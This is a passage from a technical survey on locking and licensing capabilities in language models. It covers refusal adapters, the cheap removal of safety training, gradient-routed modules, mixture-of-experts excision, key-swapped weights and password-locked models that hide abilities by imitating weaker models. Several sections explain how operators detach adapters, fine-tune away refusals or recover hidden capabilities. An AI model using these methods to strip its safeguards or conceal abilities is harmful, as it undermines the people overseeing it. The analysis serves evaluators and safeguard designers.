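*Locket*, by He, Duddu and Asokan, comes closest to a licensing system. It is designed for a chatbot company that wants to sell features one at a time. The company trains one refusal adapter for each feature it might lock, such as mathematics or database queries. When a customer pays for mathematics, the company records the purchase in the customer's profile. At the next session, its access-control software finds the features the customer has not bought, merges the adapters for those features and attaches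 the result to a fixed base model. The model then does the customer's mathematics but refuses database queries. A customer who has bought everything gets the base model with no adapter.

Training penalises each adapter for changing the model's answers to ordinary questions. It also rewards refusal over a correct answer on the locked feature, even while the software disturbs the model's internal state in whatever direction most encourages it to answer. This is meant to prepare the lock for users who try to persuade the model to answer.

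Combining several locks caused trouble at first. When the researchers simply added the adapters together, the refusals reinforced each other, and the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". Their remedy limits the combined correction in each layer:

‖Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂ + …‖ ≤ τ × max ‖Δ*W*ᵢ‖

The double bars denote the most that a correction can stretch any input, and τ is at most one. If the sum exceeds the limit, the software scales it down, so the maximum stretch from several locks combined is no greater than that from the strongest lock alone.

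The scores below are for DeepSeek-7B-Math, a model specialised for mathematics. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge are the share of correct answers, and scores for database queries and summaries measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | No adapter | Mathematics locked | Database queries locked | Mathematics, queries and summaries locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
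| Database queries | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Every locked feature scored zero, in all combinations of the four features and on all three of the main test models. The unlocked features mostly kept their scores. Locket reports a utility loss of at most 7 per cent, meaning percentage points. In the worst case, Llama-3-8B's mathematics score fell by a quarter, from 0.28 to 0.21, when the locks covered database queries and general knowledge. The general-knowledge test includes mathematics questions, so the two features overlap.

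The locks also resisted hostile prompts. The strongest automated attack got past them at most 5 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 97 per cent for an older method in which the model answers only if the prompt contains a secret password.

Locket worked on a model with 70 billion weights too, although general knowledge fell from 0.81 to 0.75 with the other three features locked. Results became uneven with more locks. When six features, including history, were locked on the mathematics model, its accuracy on history questions fell from 54 per cent to 12 per cent rather than to zero. With all eight locked, every score was zero again. The extra features were closely related school and university subjects, which makes this a hard case, but a regulator's categories might overlap just as much, since advice on children's doses is not cleanly separate from advice on adults' doses.

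### Leaving the adapter off

All of Locket's robustness results assume that the customer can only send prompts. An operator who holds the base model can also detach the adapter that locks it. The "No adapter" column gives the scores for this removal test, with mathematics returning to 0.40 and database queries to 0.93. Detaching an adapter took 0.02 seconds on the researchers' machine, and nothing has to be rebuilt afterward.

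CLEAR has the same difficulty, more visibly. To assess how risky a prompt is, its software first runs every request through the model with the safety adapter switched off. An operator who controls the software could leave the adapter off and use the unrestrained model.

An issuer might respond by reversing the arrangement. The developer would merge the refusal adapter into the weights before release, keep the original weights private and lease out a second adapter, −*BA*, that cancels the first. A hospital that lost its lease would then have only the restrained model. This fits a use that Locket proposes, in which medical or legal functions stay locked until a regulator approves them for a particular user or region.

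The reversed design is an improvement because expiry now removes permission instead of a safeguard. The cancelling adapter would still need the same protection in use as any other artifact. A more serious problem is that the operator may not need the adapter, because the operator holds the restrained weights and can train them further. The design is therefore only as effective as the restraint's resistance to further training.

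### How durable trained-in restraint is

In 2023, researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model of the time, for less than $200 of computing. This is the best-known estimate of the cost, and Toh and Jain (2026) still cite it in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Casper and colleagues mention a more recent estimate of tens of dollars. Newer work has focused on whether any model or defence can resist such removal at all.

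The results of the broadest test so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), are not encouraging. The researchers subjected 21 open models, including five that others had hardened, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. They also required each altered model to keep at least 90 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test, because an attack can otherwise produce a model that agrees to everything and knows very little. When they dropped this condition, one model's knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

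All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did not seem to resist tampering better, since those with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93 in early tests.

The defences mostly failed, and the one with the clearest effect, TAR, also made the model much less accurate. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the hardened model correctly answered only about 18 per cent of the general-knowledge questions, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

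Defences did better against weak attacks. After Hossain and colleagues carefully tuned one defence, a limited attack on one model scored 0.07, down from 0.56 before the tuning. Full-strength attacks on the two defences they tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. Such defences might therefore hinder a careless or half-hearted operator, which is useful if most operators are like that, but they would not stop one who had decided to remove the restraint.

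Hossain and colleagues tested mainly small models and only safeguards that work by refusal, so their findings don't cover models that never learned the dangerous material. Within those limits, other recent assessments agree with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open models as relatively easy to remove. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reported an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in a pilot test of open models that someone had already modified to remove them.

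Restraint can also disappear by accident. Harmless fine-tuning raised the harmfulness scores in Hossain and colleagues' tests, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) starts from the problem that an ordinary adapter for a specialist subject can leave the combined model without its refusals. If the hospital trained an adapter on its own discharge letters, the model might unintentionally lose its dosing restraint. An inspector who later found the model answering forbidden questions could not tell from that alone whether the hospital had cheated. The issuer would have to test the combination the hospital runs, and again after each local change.

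### Where the issuer controls the machine

Defenders of restraint artifacts can fairly object that the removal test assumes the worst place to run a restrained model. On the provider's own servers, customers cannot detach an adapter or train the weights. They can only try to get around the restraint with prompts, and Locket's locks withstood such attempts at least 95 per cent of the time. Toh and Jain note that the provider can also watch for misuse, limit the rate of requests, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or retire the model. Some providers do let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used such a service to remove a model's protections, but the provider can detect this and revoke access.

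The objection is right, but a provider that runs the model itself has little need for a hardware-bound lease. Binding the adapter to approved hardware might protect it from theft or from a dishonest employee, but the customer's access doesn't depend on that binding.

In the harder case, the machine is in the hospital's building, but the issuer effectively controls it because the whole model runs inside a TEE and the approved software always attaches the refusal adapter. The hospital cannot leave the adapter off as long as the TEE remains secure and the base model is not available elsewhere. The protection comes from sealing the base model, and the adapter only determines what the restraint is. The adapter is still useful because the issuer can correct a dosing rule by replacing a small file.

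A cooperative hospital could benefit from a small refusal adapter even without a TEE, because it doesn't want its model to give dangerous advice and the adapter is a quick way to deliver a fix. But the issuer should let the adapter keep working indefinitely, since a missed renewal would bring the dangerous advice back.

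## Artifacts that hold a capability the base model lacks

When the lease on a capability artifact runs out, the hospital is left with a weaker model rather than a less restrained one. Suppose the developer kept detailed knowledge of children's doses out of the base model and put it in a separate module. Without the module, the model would give poor dosing advice or none, and nobody could improve its advice by deleting a file. The difficult part is training a base model that really lacks the ability.

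The most direct way to make a base model that lacks a capability is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text without material on biological threats. Its stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 per cent of documents, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. Such a model is a good comparison for the removal test because it never acquired the knowledge. But each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wanted to switch four subjects on and off independently would need sixteen training runs.

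### Gradient routing

During training, a language model predicts the next word fragment of a text. The training software measures the error and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how a small change to that weight would affect the error. Ordinary training then adjusts every weight to reduce the error, so what the model learns from a virology paper ends up in weights also used for grammar and cooking.

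Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the developer choose which weights a given text may change. In its simplest form, the update for one weight θ is

θ ← θ − η · *m*(*z*) · ∂*L*(*z*)/∂θ

where *z* is the training text, *L*(*z*) is the model's error on it and η is the size of the step. The mask *m*(*z*) is one if this text may change this weight and zero if it may not. If virology text may change only the weights of one module, knowledge of virology should gather there, and the developer can detach the module after training.

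Cloud and colleagues ran an early, crude test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, and the results were encouraging. They picked 20 word fragments, including "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", and confined what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and let it relearn what it could from two virology documents. After that, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text.

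Knowledge that nobody had labelled also gathered in the chosen region. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal state, and that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption and suggest that once a region handles a topic, it also helps to predict unlabelled text on that topic, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. Absorption would be valuable in practice because no developer can label a whole training collection correctly.

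Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much retraining it takes to reverse the removal. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, used gradient routing to concentrate biology knowledge in a small set of weights, and then deleted those weights. The model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text to predict such text as well as a model that had trained on everything. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal state on a chosen topic, needed only 13 million. By this measure gradient routing did as well as filtering, but it slowed general training by about 6 per cent.

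### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned gradient routing into something closer to a licensable product. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that processes one word fragment at a time. GRAM keeps that block as the core and adds a small extra block for each sensitive subject:

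*h*_out = *E*_core(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + …

Each *m* is a switch, set to one or zero. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, at a rate the developer sets. The core always learns from general text, and the software occasionally switches on a random module during this training so that the core can work with or without one. After training, setting a module's switch to zero removes its subject from the model.

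The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes, far larger than most restraint artifacts but still easy to send to a hospital.

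Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and find the point in its training when it predicted text on a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through training. Their fullest published figures are for a small model trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics in modules.

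| | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Removed topic after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtered base model with LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to give uninformative predictions on the unwanted topic, but a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of its ability on that topic. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models in every column.

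Predicting a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary English, so a ratio of 0.77 may reflect a better removal than it appears to. The loss of capability is clearer in the generated stories. One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his house. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a glowing object in the yard and a small alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

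On the four real subjects, GRAM again roughly matched filtering, using a fifth of the training compute. Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With their modules off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size and recovered less with fine-tuning. In a summary of the work, they point out that this is a relative measure. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The widening gap therefore offers little reassurance to an issuer worried about a fixed danger, such as whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

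The developer has to decide how often the core may learn from sensitive text. In the story experiments, removed topics scored 0.69 and kept topics 0.88 when the core never learned from it, compared with 0.89 and 1.04 when it always did. Letting more of the subject leak into the base model therefore gives paying customers a better module. In the 800-million-weight model, the core learned from about half of the sensitive batches.

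For a leased artifact, the LoRA result may be the most useful. This method trains the base model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains an adapter on the sensitive text. On the four real subjects it did about as well as GRAM, and filtering is the only change it requires to how the developer trains the base model. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once. Switching on all four modules left virology performance as good as before, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together made every subject worse. Both GRAM modules and LoRA adapters can run at partial strength, so an issuer could in principle lease a weaker version of a capability.

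Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of training. A developer who already has a capable model needs a way to move knowledge that is already in the weights, and models built as a mixture of experts offer one. In these models, each layer has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each word fragment and runs only the few with the highest scores:

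*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*)*E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *K* highest-scoring experts

Here *x* is the model's internal state for that fragment, *E*ᵢ is an expert and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model, has 256 experts in each of 40 layers and selects eight at a time. Developers adopted this design to save computation, but it also divides the model into detachable pieces.

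The pieces don't correspond neatly to subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a three-stage method intended to make some of them do so.

1. **Relocation.** REX counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and scales down the originals to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. General text can change only the original experts and the router, and it runs with the new experts blocked. Extra penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. In four of the six experiments the new experts kept their copied values throughout, so the training consisted of fading the knowledge in the originals and redirecting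 the router.
2. **Excision and clean-up.** The developer cuts out the new experts and applies a light dose of RMU to what remains.
3. **Further training and delivery.** The developer puts the experts back, gives the complete model ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, and cuts the experts out again. Authorised users get the complete model and the public gets the cut one.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models. The scores below are percentages on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25.

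| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Experts cut out, no clean-up | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Experts cut out, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleaned model with the experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Complete model given further training, then cut | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Cut model given further training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

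The new experts look like a good capability artifact at first. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8, so a customer with a lease would get nearly the original ability. Removing them also hurts performance more than removing other experts. Intern-S2 scored 64 without the new experts, compared with about 79 without eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer.

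But on this test, cutting out the experts removed less than half of the knowledge, and the clean-up removed most of the rest. RMU is the method that Shilov and colleagues found easy to reverse. Jin and colleagues emphasise the fifth row of the table, where REX beat every usable rival among nine unlearning methods. With RMU alone, for instance, Qwen's score climbed back to 78.3. In that row, however, the developer trained the model further with the new experts in place to absorb any hazardous knowledge, and then cut them out.

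A hospital without a lease would not have those experts, so the last row is closer to its situation. On Qwen and Intern-S2, further training on ordinary instruction data, from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life sciences, brought the score back almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. They did not test an operator who deliberately teaches the model biology again.

REX held up better on cybersecurity, where the cut Qwen model scored 35.9 after further training, compared with 57.6 for the original. But this benchmark is harder for all of these models, so there was less capability to remove.

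### Private experts that run only on request

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, added new experts to a model without changing its existing weights. They gave two of the last layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, 16 private experts each, and trained only these experts and their router on 16 million tokens of tool-use examples. The router's options in those two layers depend on an authorisation that the user's text cannot alter. If the authorisation is valid, the router can choose only private experts. If it is missing, malformed or negative, the router can choose only the original ones. The software excludes the forbidden experts before the router makes its selection.

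Huang and Singh separate three claims about such a system.

- **Non-participation:** if the authorisation is negative, no private expert runs.
- **Isolation:** training the private experts changes nothing in the original model.
- **Separation:** on a stated set of tasks, the model does better with the private experts than without them.

The separation claim is a difference between average scores:

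Δ = average of [*S*(*x*, authorised) − *S*(*x*, public)]

where *S* is the score on task *x* and "public" means the original model.

The evidence for non-participation is strong within its limits. The tests were attempts to reach the private experts by impersonating administrators, sending corrupted authorisations, mixing authorised and unauthorised requests in a batch, and reusing stored computations. No private expert ran in 96 events where the system should have refused. Records from monitoring code attached directly to the experts matched the router's logs. The evidence for isolation is that digital fingerprints of the original weights were the same before and after training.

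The effect of the private experts depended on the task. Adding them raised the share of clean tool use from 50.7 to 72.0 per cent on one outside benchmark and from 56 to 61 per cent on a set of tasks similar to the training data. On a third benchmark, kept sealed until the end, it went from 15.0 to 14.4 per cent. When the experiment was repeated on a different model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the score rose from 9 to 36 per cent.

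In the sealed benchmark, the lock worked perfectly, but the unauthorised user lost no performance without the private experts. Showing that a module did not run therefore does not show that the model lacks the capability. The rest of the model may be able to do the same task another way, especially when it is as capable as these models are. An issuer could truthfully certify that a leased virology module had not run since its lease expired, and the hospital's model might still answer virology questions. Only the removal test can establish whether it can do so.

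A system can also be useful without being reliably locked. Huang and Singh trained a LoRA adapter of the same size on the same data, and it scored 70.7 per cent on the outside benchmark, close to the private experts. They then put a software switch in front of it. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times with the switch off, compared with nearly 2.9 million times with it on. This may be a fault in one implementation, but an auditor should check what ran instead of relying on the switch setting.

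All of this assumes that the adversary can only send requests. Huang and Singh exclude anyone who can alter the weights, the software or the machine, so their threat model doesn't cover a hospital that runs the model on its own server. For local use, the private experts and the code that selects them would have to run inside a TEE. The same applies to GRAM and REX.

### What it takes to get the ability back

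Most published attacks are too small to show how much training an operator would need to replace a lost module. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens per subject and describe this as a limited adversary. They expect that an attacker with substantially more data or compute would partly recover the capability, even from filtered models.

The fixed budget also gives the larger models an advantage. Half a million tokens was about a fifth of the text used to train each module for the model with 50 million weights, but only about 0.2 per cent for the one with 5 billion. Some of the improvement with scale may therefore come from the attack using less data relative to the training text.

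Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle to training a missing capability into the base model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, training on the 92 million tokens that reversed Shilov and colleagues' removal would take one modern data-centre GPU about six minutes, because their model was so small. The 300 million tokens of biology text that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood would take about nine hours. Those models resisted retraining better than any unlearned model has, but a hospital could keep training for another week. Rosati and colleagues also found that part of a filtered model's apparent resistance can disappear when an attacker rescales its weights.

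The text may be harder to get, depending on its source. Roland and colleagues took their virology papers from Europe PMC, a public repository, so an operator could download the same papers and train a new module. A module trained on a drug company's unpublished trial records would be much harder to replace. Capability artifacts therefore seem better suited to protecting private knowledge than to containing dangerous knowledge already in the scientific literature. When the knowledge is public, they only raise the cost and skill needed to gain the capability.

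### Entangled skills, missing labels and other sources

Anthropic says some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method, and calls this a deeper open problem. Cloud and colleagues observe, for example, that general biology includes much of what somebody would need to make a biological weapon. A filter or module that removes only the weapons material might leave enough to reconstruct what was removed, while one that removes more would make the model useless for biology.

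The damage appears in REX's results. The cleaned Intern-S2 model lost little general knowledge overall, but it scored 68.2 per cent on ten biology and health subjects, compared with 85.8 per cent after the same clean-up without relocation and excision. If a hospital's biosecurity module expired, its model could become worse at medicine. This is a serious objection to using such modules on a ward, and it applies with more force to children's doses, which depend on the same pharmacology as everyone else's.

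Every method here also needs text labelled by subject, and labels are expensive and often wrong. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier built for *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents only at 44 per cent precision, so more than half the documents it flags are harmless.

Gradient routing works better than filtering or LoRA when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels from a model with 400 million weights and let every module learn from the unlabelled text. With the modules removed, GRAM's ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had treated the unlabelled text as general. This result required much smaller modules than usual. The labels were also hidden at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of document consistently, such as those that discuss a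 hazard in unusual terms. How well absorption works in that case is unknown.

Finally, the operator can get the knowledge from somewhere else, for instance by pasting a textbook into the prompt. None of the defences tested in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attacker who combined such text with fine-tuning. A LessWrong commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge themselves. Roland and colleagues replied that a developer could monitor inputs to a closed model, and that having to supply millions of tokens of virology at least makes the attack harder. It also makes attacking a locally run model harder, but the developer cannot monitor the prompts on a hospital's server.

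The operator could also switch to a different model. In 2025 *Deep Ignorance* put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, a module that supplies an ability found in the best closed models may stay useful for about a year before a free model offers something similar.

### Authorised use

While the lease is valid, the module gives the hospital the full capability and does not govern how anyone uses it. A dosing module can be wrong about doses. A researcher at a vetted laboratory can ask the virology module for something the licence forbids, or pass its answers to a colleague who has no licence. Huang and Singh say that their guarantee does not cover copied answers and that tools and outside actions need their own authorisation checks.

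The complete model is more dangerous than the cut one, so it needs refusal training, monitoring and the other ordinary safeguards at least as much. Researchers don't yet know how well these measures combine with GRAM. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether instruction tuning, the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse, would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules.

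## Small secret keys that complete or rearrange the weights

A GRAM module for a model with 800 million weights fills about 100 megabytes. A credential can be much smaller if the operator already holds nearly all the weights and lacks only a secret that makes them fully usable. That secret might be a phrase, a list of parts to swap or a set of missing numbers. How well it works as a control depends on whether a hospital without it has to find that exact secret or can get the same result another way.

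### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest secret is a password that the user types along with the question. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to study whether testers could bring out a model's hidden abilities. They trained models with about seven billion weights on two sets of answers to the same questions. The models learned to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For instance, a capable programming model learned to imitate the poor code of a model with one billion weights.

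On tasks that call for long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning a locked model on a single worked example, without the password, was often enough to recover most of its hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Even when each subject had its own password, training on correct answers in one subject usually unlocked the others too. Rewarding the model whenever its answer passed a check, without showing it correct answers, also often worked, but it failed when almost none of the locked model's answers passed.

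The weights contain the ability with or without the password, and the training that installs the lock mostly teaches the model when to use that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models that had the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that were locked later.

*SudoLM* (2024) uses a string of random word fragments as the password. Nobody will guess it, but an operator who can fine-tune the model doesn't need it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reported that ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden ability in two password-locked Mistral models, while directly changing their attention heads recovered most of it.

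### Two models in one set of weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, moved the credential from the prompt into the arrangement of the weights. They call the result a Tiered Language Model. The developer releases every weight, and anyone who loads them unchanged gets an ordinary public model. A secret key lists pairs of parts to swap, and after the swaps the same weights form a second model with extra abilities.

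The swapped parts are attention heads, which control how a model draws on earlier words, and single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each swap exchanges a part and its connecting weights with those of a part of the same kind in another layer. The swaps move about 5 per cent of the model's weights.

Swapping weights in a finished model only damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent. The model has to learn to work in both arrangements from the beginning, so the developer must choose the key before pretraining starts.

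During pretraining, the model practises on the same public text in both arrangements. The training software calculates one gradient for each, *g*_public and *g*_keyed, and uses them differently for different weights:

movable weights: *g*_keyed

all other weights: ½*g*_public + ½*g*_keyed

Training can reduce the public model's errors only by adjusting weights other than the movable ones. The public model therefore depends less on the movable weights, which the developer will change later.

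The developer then teaches the keyed model its private material. This stage freezes everything except the movable weights, *S*, and minimises

*L*(*S*) = *L*_private(*S*) + β · KL(*p*_before ‖ *p*_now)

*L*_private is the keyed model's error on the private text. The other term penalises changes to the public model, which contains the same movable weights in different places and could change as a side effect. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Here it compares the public model's predictions on public text before private training, *p*_before, with its current ones, *p*_now. The constant β sets how heavily any drift is penalised. El Feghali and colleagues used 0.1. Lower values let the keyed model learn more of the private material but changed public behaviour more.

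### What the key unlocks

El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They trained the larger model in its keyed arrangement on four billion tokens of Spanish. In that arrangement, the model's Spanish improved steadily and its English held up. In the public arrangement, its Spanish did not improve and its English did not get worse.

They also trained the keyed arrangement of the larger model to follow instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions with another language model as judge, rose from about 50 per cent to above 85 per cent, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15 per cent. The two rates add up to roughly 100, as they would if the judge were comparing the arrangements with each other. In that case, the 15 per cent follows from the 85 per cent, and neither figure measures how good the answers were in absolute terms.

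The key made the clearest difference in a memory test on the smaller model. The researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The model recalled every fact exactly with the key and none without it.

A developer can also nest several keys. A version of the small model had three, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each level included the languages below it. Public performance barely changed as the researchers added keys.

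In the main experiments, training both arrangements at every step roughly doubled the computation needed for pretraining. In separate runs of the small model, training the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps cut the extra computation to about 5 per cent and worked nearly as well. The public model also needed about 6 per cent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error.

### Getting in without the key

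El Feghali and colleagues gave an attacker all the weights and let the attacker fine-tune the public model on half of the 400 biographies. The model soon memorised that half. After 100 passes through the data, it still recalled nothing from the other half and did no better than a model that had never been trained on any of the biographies.

This is good evidence that the facts don't leak into the public model. The researchers contrast it with password-locked models, which a few examples can unlock, but those experiments tested skills, and learning to solve one equation helps a model solve the next. Learning one invented person's salary doesn't help it work out another's. Nobody tried the same attack on the Spanish or instruction-following skills.

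To compare file sizes, El Feghali and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter with 1 per cent as many weights as the 180-million-weight model. It predicted Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did, which suggests that an operator trying to get around the key could train such an adapter on the same public text instead. Teaching Spanish to the keyed arrangement of that small model had taken about two and a half hours on eight data-centre GPUs. The key therefore protects private facts much better than publicly available skills, as was also true of detachable modules.

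The next test simulated an attacker who has stolen part of the key. The researchers applied random subsets of the correct swaps, drawing 100 subsets of each size, and asked the model for the invented facts. Accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90 per cent of the swaps were in place, then rose steeply.

That cliff is reassuring about partial theft, but it doesn't rule out a clever search. The keyed arrangement also predicts ordinary English well, which anyone can measure without knowing the secret facts. An attacker might therefore be able to improve a partial key by watching for small gains in prediction. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches among the attacks they have not tried.

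An attacker can also use the weights to help guess which neurons are movable, because private training tends to leave those neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. An attacker who knew how many parts were movable could identify about 54 per cent of them by picking those with the smallest weights, but would still have to work out which parts swap with each other.

### How long the key is

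If a key could put 1,000 parts in any order, there would be 1,000! possibilities (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on). Identifying one of them takes

log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits

or about one kilobyte. Tiered Language Models use only pairwise swaps, so there are fewer possibilities. Sorting 1,000 parts into 500 pairs takes about 4,262 bits, half as much.

The real keys are longer than this because they also have to specify which parts move. For a model with *N* parts and *k* swaps, the number of possible keys is

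*N*! / ((*N* − 2*k*)! · 2ᵏ · *k*!)

El Feghali and colleagues applied this formula separately to attention heads and neurons, then added the results. They compared the total with an adapter containing 1 per cent of the model's weights.

| Model size (weights) | Smallest possible key | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 180 million | 5.85 KiB | 3 MiB |
| 650 million | 12.71 KiB | 11 MiB |
| 1 billion | 16.70 KiB | 16 MiB |
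| 100 billion | 265.58 KiB | 1.9 GiB |

These are theoretical sizes for perfectly compressed keys. The researchers' key files list each swap as text, with brackets and digits, and take up considerably more space. Even an inefficient key would be tiny compared with the model it unlocks. The researchers showed that the adapter matches the key's performance only for the smallest model.

### Withholding the most important numbers

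Other schemes withhold some of the weights. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "model locking" for methods that make a model work properly only with a secret, and describes them as much less developed than methods for proving ownership after a theft.

In AdaLoc, the method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, the developer selects the 5 per cent of neurons in each layer that have the largest weights, sets those weights to zero in the released file, and keeps the original values as the key. The neurons' positions are not secret, since anyone with the file can see where the zeros are. The developer can later update the model by changing only the withheld values, so customers need a new key but not a new copy of the other weights.

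Without the key, the models did no better than guessing. An image classifier's accuracy on a test with 100 categories fell from 88.9 to 1.0 per cent. The accuracy of BERT, an early language model, on a test of sorting news stories into four categories fell from 87.2 to 25.3 per cent. All the models tested were classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, and were far smaller than current language models. The key would also grow with the model. For a model with eight billion weights, a key containing five per cent of them would hold 400 million numbers, or 800 megabytes at two bytes each.

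In the recovery test, an attacker fine-tuned the locked model on up to 20 per cent of the training data. Accuracy reached at most 28.3 per cent on pictures of clothing, 26.6 per cent on everyday objects and 6.1 per cent on the test with 100 categories, compared with around 90 per cent on all three with the key. But a simple classifier trained from scratch on a fifth of the 60,000 clothing training pictures gets most answers right. The low scores therefore probably reflect the limits of this repair method more than the limits of what an operator with that data could achieve. The tests also do not cover attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key, from which they would know that the missing neurons were the largest in each layer.

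LoREnc, whose locked GPT-2 could only repeat the letter "a" and a quotation mark, withholds patterns that run through a whole table of weights. Ahn and colleagues split each table as

*W* = *W̃* + *L*

where *L* contains the few strongest patterns in *W*, usually four, and *W̃* is what remains. The developer then adds *L* to an adapter's own correction, *BA*, and divides the sum again. Its few strongest patterns become a small restoration key, and the weaker remainder becomes the encrypted adapter, which the operator receives along with *W̃*. With everything in place, the model computes *W* + *BA*, exactly as it would have with an ordinary adapter.

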